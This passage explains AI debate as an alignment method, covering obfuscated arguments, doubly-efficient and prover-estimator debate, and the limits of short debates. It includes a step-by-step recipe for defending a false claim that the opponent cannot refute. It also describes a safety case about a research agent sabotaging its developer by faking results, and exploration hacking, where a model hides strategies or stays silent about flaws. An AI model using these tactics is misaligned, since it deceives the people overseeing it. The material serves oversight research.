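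Wei Dai pressed this point in a forum discussion in 2025, asking what would happen if an AI system built on debate answered physics questions with Newton's theory, which is wrong in some circumstances. A researcher working on debate replied that people could often know the limits within which they had tested a theory. If the AI systems had found a better theory but couldn't justify it to people through debate, they could still convince people that a question lies outside the range in which Newton's theory is reliable, and the debate would end with an admission of ignorance.

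The researcher accepted that this would limit what people could get from their AI systems, which would know the better theory when people could not use it. The approach would fail if people needed that theory to keep up in a competition among several AI systems, but the researcher thought there was a chance that the world would not turn out that way. Wei Dai doubted that the comparison applied to philosophy, where people know that some of their theories give wrong answers but can't say exactly where those theories can be trusted.

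## False claims the opponent cannot expose

A debater that doesn't know the answer can admit it, or it can assert an answer and challenge its opponent to disprove it. The opponent then has to know that the claim is false, find the flaw in the argument for it, and show that flaw to the judge. The proposal's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, assumes that a capable opponent can do all of this. Critics described false claims that can defeat an opponent even when it is as capable as the liar.

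### Claims that only one side has checked

In a 2018 discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, one commenter objected that rival suppliers debating each other would have a lot of private information. If one claimed that its product was "made out of baby unicorns", the other probably couldn't refute it, because it wouldn't know how its rival makes things. Each supplier would then have an incentive to be as dishonest as possible about what only it knows.

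AI debaters would presumably start from the same public information, but the commenter pointed out that computation creates new information, which can be private. Suppose Alice spends the time before a debate running an expensive simulation of a bridge in high winds, while Bob works on something else. If the simulated bridge collapsed and Alice reports that it held, Bob can't check her report during the debate. He can ask her for the state of the simulation at the halfway point and dispute one half, but he has to repeat much of the work to know which half to dispute.

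In the digit game, no debater could fake a pixel. According to Irving and colleagues, any debate about material too large for the judge to read works only if the debaters can't lie about the parts they reveal. A debater can lie about the result of a private computation, so it doesn't meet this condition.

In 2019, Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example that involves no private information. Suppose the world contains exactly one black swan, and Alice claims there are none. She argues that if one existed, Bob could point to it. If Bob is too weak to find it, Alice wins with a false claim. Irving said the case for short debates relies heavily on very strong debaters, and that real debaters will not be infinitely strong.

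The better Bob is at searching, the more the judge can learn from his silence. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability that black swans exist. If Bob would find an existing black swan 90% of the time, his silence raises the probability that none exist to 91%. If he would find it one time in a thousand, his silence leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%. A judge who can't estimate Bob's ability to search doesn't know how much to change the probability when he is silent.

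### Equal strength and shared thoughts

Self-play keeps the debaters about equally strong, but one can still have a much harder task than the other. Alice only has to say that there are no black swans, while Bob has to search the world for one. Similarly, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but recovering them from their product may take impractically long.

In Section 6.2, Irving and colleagues propose letting the debaters see each other's activations. Without this, debaters with limited computing power are like chess players, who both see the whole board but not each other's plans. Sharing activations makes the two debaters in effect one agent competing against itself. Training has to treat the activations as fixed inputs, because Alice might otherwise learn to shape her own activations to influence Bob.

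Access to Alice's activations could help Bob with the bridge. If her network still represents the true result, he may be able to read it there. In the 2018 thread, Christiano likewise hoped that sharing activations would let one debater know about subtle flaws that the other had planted. But Bob would still have to prove to the judge what he had read, and he can't read something that Alice doesn't know. For example, she may deny that black swans exist without having seen the one that does.

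Irving also wanted to let Bob show the judge Alice's thoughts, so that Bob could argue that she said something only because she was thinking something malicious. He told the Future of Life Institute that anyone can accuse anyone else of having a malicious thought, but the accusation is useless in a debate unless the accuser can point to the thought. Pointing to it would require interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent. Irving expected an advanced system's thoughts to be so advanced that just describing them might take something like a debate. He called this "a problem that we have not really solved".

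### Arguments with a flaw nobody can locate

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described a problem that remained after cross-examination had made debaters commit to what their words meant. A dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false claim. Both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
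2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would support your answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
4. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of these two statements in the same way, and continue.

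Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic. Alice has to defend a claim F, which both debaters know is false. She picks a claim A that both consider 50% likely and asserts two things, A and "if A, then F". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false, so Alice's second assertion is false only if A is true. Exactly one of her two assertions is therefore false, but neither debater knows which.

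Alice then defends both assertions with two more claims, B and C, which also have even odds. Her argument now has four steps that together imply F.

| Step | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

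One step is always false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice can keep splitting the steps. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, and any given step has a 99.9% chance of being true.

The debate follows a single path to one step, which the judge checks. Bob has to guess at each of the ten splits, so he reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge finds the disputed step true and sides with Alice. Reading Alice's activations wouldn't help Bob, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Admitting ignorance wouldn't help him either, because he knows that F is false, just not where the flaw is.

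Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if any part of an argument is false, a strong debater can find that part and steer the debate towards it. The reasoning behind short debates depends on this, because a single path can represent the whole tree of arguments only if the debaters know which path to take. An obfuscated argument can prevent even a strong debater from knowing which path leads to the false part.

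Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. In 2020 nobody knew the primes, but a standard test shows that the number is composite without revealing them. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can pick a value X and argue that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X. If X is well chosen, the honest debater can't tell which half of the argument to attack, since knowing this reliably at every split would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would trick a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to name a factor therefore proves little.

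The team was more worried about its physics puzzles, where dishonest arguments look much like honest ones. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, including the one about the iceberg. These arguments also worked in debates without the team's formal rules, although dishonest debaters had easier tactics there. The evidence is limited because the team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. One researcher added that people might be worse at this strategy than AI systems would be.

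### Why the judge cannot simply distrust long arguments

True arguments can be long, so the judge can't safely reject every long argument that the opponent says contains a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano sketched part of the honest argument for two of the physics puzzles. With less than half of each argument written out, the sketches contained about 30 claims for one puzzle and more than 20 for the other.

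Suppose Alice gives an argument of 1,024 steps and Bob says, "There is a mistake in this, but I can't tell you where." Either Alice is dishonest and one step is false, or every step is true and Bob is lying. The judge hears the same words in both cases. If the judge sides with Alice unless Bob locates the mistake, a dishonest Alice can win with an obfuscated argument, one whose false step Bob can't find. If the judge sides with Bob, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long true argument by making the same claim.

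Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, the chance of hitting the one false step is just under 10%. A judge who started at even odds and found nothing wrong in 100 steps should think there is only about a 53% chance that the argument is sound. To be sure, the judge would have to check nearly all the steps, and a model that imitates the judge could do that without any debate.

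The honest debater might be able to explain why its own argument is easier to check. A commenter suggested holding a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated, and one of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step. But the researcher worried that an expert who has solved many physics problems may distrust an argument only because its approach to the question feels messy. That feeling may be reliable but hard to defend to a judge.

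Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make its conclusion wrong. Later theoretical work has developed both possibilities.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a debate in which the debaters must be able to write out and check the whole argument. The simplest version has three steps.

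1. Alice carries out the whole task and writes down every step in a form that a person could check.
2. Bob reads all of it and names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, and the result decides the debate.

Alice can't use an obfuscated argument here. In the logic example, she would have to write out her evidence for A, and she has none. To show that RSA-2048 has no factors by trying every possible factor, she would have to write out more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps.

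The theorem concerns any computation of *T* steps, some of which call on human judgment. The honest debater needs work proportional to *T* log *T*, only slightly more than doing the task itself. The judge's work grows with the length of a single question multiplied by log *T*, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however large *T* becomes. The protocol uses cross-examination so that the judge doesn't have to read the whole record. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. This fixes a weakness of the 2018 theorem, which required the honest debater to have unlimited computing power too. The method is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can work within realistic limits.

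People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

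This version requires the final answer to be insensitive to small changes in human opinion. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K*δ, for some fixed number *K*. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so the protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Even with *K* = 1, the judge would draw millions of samples to settle one disputed step under the constants in the published protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a general result and did not present these constants as a practical design.

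The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues think may overestimate AI systems' abilities. They also leave open whether the method can work when people judge some questions wrongly.

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that it covers fewer questions than the 2018 proposal, which was meant to settle questions whose full argument is far too long for anyone to write down. Doubly-efficient debate works only for questions where a debater can produce the entire argument and a patient person could check it. For a large piece of software, the debater would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

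### Asking the opponent for probabilities

The other option is to leave the argument unexpanded but stop requiring Bob to know where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Alice the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her.
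2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities decides whether the larger claim comes out true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
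5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

The four-step logic argument shows why obfuscation stops helping Alice. Bob doesn't know which step is false, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which makes F certainly false. Alice picks a step and says that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 if the judge finds the step true and loses 0.75 if the judge finds it false. The first outcome is three times as likely, so on average she gains nothing. If she could choose a step she knew was true, she would gain 0.25 every time.

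This also protects an honest Alice. If all four steps are true and she knows it, Bob can't defeat her by vaguely doubting each one, because with 75% confidence in each he loses 0.25 whichever step she picks. Rewards grow each round, so she gains more when the judge exposes Bob's error than she lost earlier.

Debate protects less well against false claims when an argument has many steps that must all be true. With 1,024 steps, Bob can assign each a 99.9% chance and still maintain that exactly one is false. An honest Alice can then collect only about 0.001 from him, because he is almost right about every step even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with a probability of at most *ρ*ε. A smaller *ρ* means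 a more stable argument.

| Argument with twelve parts | Average doubt about each supporting part that is enough to overturn the conclusion | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in which all twelve steps must be true | 8% | 12 |
| A majority of twelve studies, eight of which show that a drug works | 25% | 4 |

The proof fails if a single step is false, so a one-in-twelve chance of error in each step is enough to cast doubt on it. The drug loses its majority only if at least two of the eight favourable studies are wrong, which corresponds to a one-in-four chance of error in each study.

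By the main theorem, if the AI system can answer every smaller claim it uses and the argument is stable, Alice has an honest strategy that earns an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. The theorem also guarantees that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with limited extra computation can hold her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. So if Alice has to commit to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, her best strategy is to answer nearly all questions correctly.

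The protocol needs stable arguments only to reward true answers. Bob can still prevent a false answer from being rewarded when the argument for it is unstable or Alice can't answer the claims it rests on, but some true answers lose as well. Even if both debaters know that a theorem is true, the protocol can't reward Alice for saying so if every argument she can find depends delicately on each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in proof-checking software and save this protocol for questions that depend on a body of evidence.

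Computation is another limit. Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers to the smaller claims, and the size of his strategy in the proof includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* claims. This factor is 512 for three claims and about 69 billion for twelve, so Alice has to split each claim into very few parts. The number of debates developers must run before training has a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With three levels (*d* = 3), that is 64 debates for *ρ* = 4 and 1,728 for *ρ* = 12.

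The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training would find a suitable Bob. It shows that one exists by describing a procedure that repeatedly corrects his probabilities against the true answers, but nobody can run this procedure because nobody has those answers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the outcome of any one debate can be wrong. The work is purely theoretical, and the protocol gives up the exchange of arguments and counterarguments that the 2018 proposal was built around.

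In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revision that corrects an error in their main theorem. The earlier version defined stability by the probability of each claim given the others, and the corrected one uses the probability of each claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

### The gap in the 2025 safety case

In May 2025, a month before the protocol appeared, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built an argument on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a company might argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company will not sabotage it, for example by faking results. Much of the argument depends on debate training making the agent honest most of the time.

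*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* compares debate with an ideal process that would take too much computation to run. This process would work through every possible argument and counterargument and consult a simulated human judge at the end of each line. If the ideal process mostly reaches the truth, and debate reaches nearly the same answers with far less computation, then debate mostly reaches the truth too. The paper identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail, because the ideal process would eventually reach the flawed step and a debate would probably miss it.

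The absence of obfuscated arguments is therefore one of the three key assumptions. The others are that the human judgments are good enough and that developers can rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Exploration hacking could also protect false claims, since the opponent might find a flaw and deliberately not mention it. No protocol that relies on the opponent's best effort deals with this.

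The researchers were optimistic that prover-estimator debate would avoid obfuscated arguments but listed the question as open. They also didn't know whether efficient algorithms could produce the debaters it needs, or whether obfuscated arguments would turn up in practice as often as the theory suggests. They had no evidence yet that the questions an AI research agent works on would be stable, and left that part of the argument blank. The theorem published the following month, in its corrected form, answers the first question for stable arguments but doesn't show which real research questions have such arguments.

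### Checking a single system without an opponent

Because the opponent may be unable to expose a lie, another option is to do without an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, and ask when a judge can check a single system instead. Complexity theorists have long known how a weak verifier can check a powerful but untrusted prover, but their methods need an exact mathematical description of every step, so they fail when some steps rely on something nobody can describe exactly, such as a person's opinion. Debate uses two debaters partly for this reason, since the 2018 theorem holds even when the judge is such a black box.

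Chen and colleagues found a method for computations that are robust, meaning the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The prover does the whole task and lists every question it would ask a person, with the answer. In the general version, it first sends checksums, short numbers calculated from the lists, so that it can't quietly change its answers later. The verifier asks a person some of the questions, and the prover uses the older methods to show that the result follows from the listed answers.

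If the result can change only when more than 1% of the answers are wrong, a prover must give more than 1% wrong answers to support a false result. A verifier who checks 300 answers at random then has less than a 5% chance of finding no errors, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. In one version of the method, the number of human judgments depends only on the fraction of wrong answers the result can tolerate. That version is secure against provers with realistic computing power. Others need more checks but are secure even against unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues also have a method that uses one query when the outside source is a database they can convert into a particular algebraic form.

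Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no method that removes the opponent and checks only some of the answers can work for all computations. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. The obfuscated argument with one false step in 1,024 is an extreme case of this, so removing the opponent doesn't solve the problem for fragile arguments.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. This protects well against scattered mistakes but less well against a system that chooses where to cheat. Suppose the verifier wants nine opinions on each of the 1,024 steps, or 9,216 in all. A dishonest system can still change the conclusion by misreporting five opinions about one step, about 0.05% of the total. The verifier would need thousands of random checks to have a good chance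 of catching it.

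## True answers that have no short argument

Most remedies for false claims that nobody can expose make the debate cover more of the argument or settle fewer questions. Doubly-efficient debate, for example, requires one debater to write out the whole argument. But in 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei had hoped that a few statements could settle a question whose full argument nobody could read. Some true answers may have no short defence, in which case a debate of limited length will tend to reward other answers.

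### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they branch, and a debate follows only one branch. An argument that looks like one long chain can often be shortened too. One debater states what the first half of the chain establishes, the other says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains.

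Their worked example is counting the primes up to a large number. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
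| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Her two counts have to add up to her previous false count, so at least one of them must be false. The judge checks the additions and finally tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

Counting the primes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> this way takes *n* rounds. For *n* = 200, the judge does 200 rounds of addition and tests one number, while the best counting method that the 2018 paper cites needs roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

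The method works only if Bob knows which half contains the lie. Otherwise, Alice has the kind of obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano described. Each half must also be easy to describe, the judge must be able to combine the halves, and the last step must be one the judge can test. The number of rounds must grow with the size of the question, though slowly.

Sometimes even that growth is unnecessary. In amplification, a related method from Christiano, a person splits a question into smaller ones for copies of the AI system to answer. Finding the best of 1,000 vacation destinations by comparing pairs takes about ten levels of splitting. A debate needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob wins only if he can name a better one.

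### What a length limit rewards

In the forum discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai used software as an example of how limiting debaters to a few short statements favours answers with short defences. To show that a program is good, a debater may have to explain its design. Without room for that, the debaters will compete on whatever takes less explaining, such as the program's speed or size, even if the judge cares more about other qualities.

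Suppose one program answers a request in 40 milliseconds and another takes 50, but the slower one is so well organised that next year's changes will take a day instead of a month. Anyone can time both programs, so one statement establishes the difference in speed. But the advantage of the better design depends on how dozens of parts fit together and on changes nobody has requested yet.

Irving accepted that the bias exists but suggested calling it a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of". He thought it unclear which description was more accurate. He considered the important question to be whether the bias led to misleading answers or only to less precise ones, including "I don't know".

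His description fits the claim about speed, but the judge was asked which program is better, and can be confident about speed without being confident about that. The bias does harm because the rules require a winner, so a debate can't end with the conclusion that one program is faster and nobody can say which is better. A debater has to persuade the judge that the question is still open, and a judge who has just seen a clear measurement may not be receptive. Training makes this worse, because after thousands of such debates the system will write fast, tangled programs from the start, and a user who takes the opening answer has no way to know what was lost.

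The objection is weaker when a debater can point to the fault. If changing a tax rate means editing forty files, Bob can point to those files, just as he could point to the one malicious passage in a book. The bias is strongest for merits that are spread evenly through a long answer, such as the pacing of a novel. Designers can't solve this by simply removing the length limit, because in Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs, a critic without one won by writing longer and longer attacks.

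### Conclusions that rest on many weak reasons

The 2018 proposal lets a debater win by refuting a single argument, however many the other side has made, whereas a speaker in a debating competition loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues need this rule so that one line of argument can represent the whole tree of possible arguments, but they acknowledge that human judges may find it unintuitive and need explicit instructions.

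The rule works poorly for a conclusion that rests on many weak reasons. If Alice has ten pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, Bob can truthfully say that each one proves little. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposes that debaters state their confidence levels, so that a weak point counts against Alice only if she has overstated it.

Wei Dai replied that this still favours the attacker. Alice has limited time to think, so many of her estimates will be off. If she is honest and well calibrated, she will be overconfident about as often as she is underconfident. Bob can pick half of her points, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one where he finds her most overconfident.

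To calculate the size of the effect in an invented case, suppose Alice's stated confidence in each point is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Points in Alice's case | Typical error in the average of her estimates | Expected overstatement of her worst point | Chance that she overstates some point by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 9% |
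| 10 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 21% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 90% |

Adding points makes Alice's case more accurate as a whole, but it also makes Bob's best target more vulnerable. He doesn't need to check every point. If there are ten and he finds the true values of five chosen at random, he can still expect to find an overstatement of 5.8.

The judge could ignore errors smaller than 10 percentage points. But an honest debater making 100 claims would still exceed that limit nine times out of ten, while a liar who overstated every claim by 9 percentage points would stay within it and inflate the whole case.

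Wei Dai considered a defence in which Alice shows that she did as well as anyone could in the time available. The judge would then need an idea of what good reasoning under time limits looks like, or Alice would have to supply one. Wei Dai thought this led back to an unsolved problem in amplification, which is how to write down a core of sound reasoning from which everything else can be built.

Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism, perhaps like this one, could stop opponents from cherry-picking. He also suggested that developers may not need one, because they could train a model to predict the outcome of a debate about each smaller question and then combine the predictions. Alice's worst estimate would then be one input among many and would not decide the debate by itself. This loses some of the efficiency of following a single path, since the system needs a good prediction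 for every point.

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, also relaxes the rule. If the prover challenges an estimate that is 7 percentage points too high, the estimator loses about 0.07 on average rather than the whole debate. The prover can still look for the worst estimate, but gains less by finding it.

### Averages, hunches and chance

Some short answers are hard to defend by narrowing the dispute. In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving gave the example of the average height of a person. If Alice says 1.6 metres and Bob disagrees, she has to give averages for two halves of the world's population. Bob picks one half, and they repeat the process until they reach one person whom somebody can measure. For eight billion people, this takes about 33 halvings.

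The 2018 paper points out two difficulties besides length. The judge has to understand how the debaters define each group, and the debaters need the average height of every group they mention. A split between Asia and the rest of the world is clear enough, but after 20 halvings each group contains about 7,600 people, and there may be no natural description of them or any record of their heights.

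Allowing chance into the debate removes nearly all of this, because the squared-error rule described earlier needs the height of only one randomly chosen person. For a claim *c*, the expected loss is

E[(*c* − *h*)²] = var(*h*) + (*c* − *μ*)²,

where *h* is the height of the person drawn and *μ* is the true average. The first term is the same for every claim, so the best claim is *μ*. Irving's general point was that for many questions the shortest argument without randomness is much longer than the shortest one with it.

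A verdict based on one randomly drawn person is noisy. Suppose the true average height is 160 cm, the standard deviation is 10 cm, and the honest debater claims 160 cm while a rival claims 165 cm. The honest claim is closer whenever the person drawn is shorter than 162.5 cm, which happens about 60% of the time. Training over many debates would still favour honesty. Someone relying on a single debate would do better to draw more people, since with 100 the honest claim wins more than 99% of the time.

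Irving said it would be "super embarrassing" if elaborate safety schemes could not answer simple statistical questions, but he thought he and his colleagues roughly knew how to solve the average-height case. His other example, the hunch that it will rain tomorrow, is harder. Anyone can estimate an average height by sampling the people it describes, but a hunch has no definite group to sample from. The debaters could draw past days that resembled today, but the system would also have to justify its judgment of which resemblances matter, and its skill lies largely in that judgment. Irving warned that debate may not be competitive with other kinds of machine learning unless it can use this sort of pattern recognition.

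#### Simulations with random steps

Section 5.9 of the 2018 paper describes a question that the halving method cannot handle even when both debaters are very strong. Halving works on a simulation, as it does with the primes, if every step follows from the one before. But if the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the chance events in her favor, so that each step is plausible even though the outcome is extremely unlikely.

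Suppose a share price rises or falls by a dollar each day with equal probability, and someone asks what it will do over 100 days. Alice wants the person to buy, so she describes a run with 70 rises and 30 falls that ends 40 dollars up. Each rise is ordinary, so Bob cannot point to a false step, even though the chance of 70 or more rises is about one in 25,000.

Irving and colleagues considered several replies for Bob:

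- He could insist that the question fix the random numbers in advance, which makes every step predictable. The debaters would then have to know what those particular numbers lead to. Irving and colleagues doubted that a real system could learn this, especially where tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in weather.
- He could find a measurement that shows something is wrong. Here, counting the rises is enough. Irving and colleagues did not believe that such a telltale measurement always exists.
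- He could present another run, equally plausible at each step, that ends 40 dollars down. This suggests that single runs can't settle the matter. But a dishonest debater could use the same trick to discredit an honest one who had shown a typical run.

They left the problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 cross-examination protocol addresses the central trick by having both debaters contribute to each random number. But it still works only if small changes in the probabilities would not overturn the answer, which may not be true of a long simulation.

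### Arguments that never settle

A debate also has to end, and under Section 5.7 of the 2018 paper, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind by the time it does. If each new statement swings the judge to the other side until the end, whoever speaks last wins. Irving and colleagues were reassured that developers can measure whether the judge is still changing sides by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

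Iyad Rahwan raised a simpler version of the worry when he told MIT Technology Review that two AI systems might get into a circular argument. A limit on the number of statements ends such an argument without settling it. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey noted in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) that a designer can automatically forbid debaters to repeat the same words, but only a judge can recognise a reworded point.

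Asking the judge for opinions along the way detects only the swings that happen before the debate ends. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, from February 2019, suggests that this may not be enough for some questions. Wei Dai, who later named the debate proposal as an influence on the post, compared philosophy to an endless game of debate in which people keep producing ideas, arguments and counter-arguments. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, perhaps after another round or two to find and repair mistakes, but potentially no fixed number of rounds is enough in philosophy.

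Wei Dai illustrated this with a theoretical computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints its answer and stops, this machine can go back and change what it has printed. It solves a problem if the changes eventually stop and the final output is right, but nobody watching can tell whether the last change has already happened. Similarly, a judge who has held the same opinion for ten statements cannot tell whether a later statement will change it.

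In the same post, Wei Dai divided philosophical reasoning into proposing new arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to past arguments. Debate, apart from its use of an opponent, is much like training a model of only the evaluating part and then searching for the arguments it rates most highly. Wei Dai saw no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts would avoid disaster, especially in the long run. Those parts also seem very hard to learn from data, because there are few examples of new ideas and nobody can observe the inner state that changes.

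A commenter suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophy, and said there would be some reason to trust them if they kept agreeing with one another and with people who had reasoned at length in a protected setting. Wei Dai answered that the models could share an error nobody had thought to test for, and might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that people had not yet discovered.

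Wei Dai points to the history of philosophy, in which people have failed to settle certain questions for thousands of years, but this does not show that no finite debate could settle them. The worry also barely applies to questions that a measurement can ultimately settle, such as whether a bridge will hold a load. It is most serious for questions about what is worth wanting. Irving replies that people can put off the largest of these, but this only helps with the ones that can wait.

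### A mathematical model of debates that are too short

Kovařík and Carey also built a model that makes several of these worries precise. In their "feature debate", a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, describes the world. The debaters are asked for a quantity *f* that depends on some of these features. Each debater states a value for *f*, and then they take turns revealing *N* features each. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying about features, reasoning that the opponent could expose a lie and the judge could check it.

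The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature revealed, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. If the judge ends with the estimate *m*, Alice's answer was *a* and Bob's was *b*, Alice scores

|*m* − *b*| − |*m* − *a*|

and Bob scores the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants the judge's estimate to end up near its own answer.

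Kovařík and Carey proved that if *f* depends on at most *N* features, the best play is to give the true answer, because either debater alone could reveal every relevant feature. The guarantee fails if *f* depends on *N* + 1 features. The worst-case error is then as large as the scale allows, and for some questions the average error is one half.

They found three ways for such debates to fail, which are easier to see in everyday examples.

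The honest debater may need a longer argument than its opponent. For example, a bridge is safe only if all ten of its beams are sound, and the judge starts out thinking each beam has an even chance of being sound. All ten are sound, but if the honest debater can reveal only five, the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at one in 32, or about 3%. The other debater doesn't need any evidence and can spend its turns on irrelevant facts.

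Some questions stay open until the judge has seen every relevant fact. Suppose ten switches control a lamp, which is on if an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who knows nine of them is still at exactly 50%, so the debaters do best to answer 50%, even though the lamp is always either on or off. Suppose instead that the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, when in fact all ten are. The judge starts with a 9% probability that the lamp is on, then confidently changes sides with each raised switch revealed, moving to 92% after the first, 7% after the second and 93% after the third.

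A dishonest debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem that would ruin the opponent's case, even though an equally unlikely fact solves it. The problem and its solution together leave the judge's estimate unchanged, but the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the solution. If each problem takes three facts to explain away, the liar can raise five problems in five turns, and the honest debater needs 15 turns to answer them.

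#### When the order of speaking matters

In this model, speaking last never hurts a debater and often helps. Kovařík and Carey turned this into a test. If swapping the order of the debaters changes the result much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The judge's final estimate is higher when the debater arguing for a higher value speaks last than when the debater arguing for a lower value does. Every answer between these two estimates is equally good for a debater, so the possible error is at least half the difference between them.

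By this test, the version of the 2018 digit experiment in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit looks bad. With four pixels, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second, compared with 83.8% and 86.7% when the liar had to commit. Irving and colleagues had suggested remedies such as simultaneous statements, two debates with the order reversed, or a handicap like the extra points that the second player receives in Go. These would make the game fair to the players but would not help a judge whose opinion still depends on the last thing said.

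#### Evidence that adds up

The model also shows how much a short debate can undervalue weak reasons. Kovařík and Carey analysed questions where the pieces of evidence are independent, so each multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor. Debaters then present their strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge's error comes entirely from the evidence each side has not presented when the debate ends.

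In an invented example, a judge starts at even odds between a true answer and a false one. The true answer has 20 weak reasons in its favour, each of which multiplies its odds by 1.5. The false answer has three strong reasons, each multiplying its odds by 4.

| Statements per debater | Odds in favour of the true answer | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12 to 1 | 11% |
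| 10 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 15 | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| 20 | 52 to 1 | 98% |

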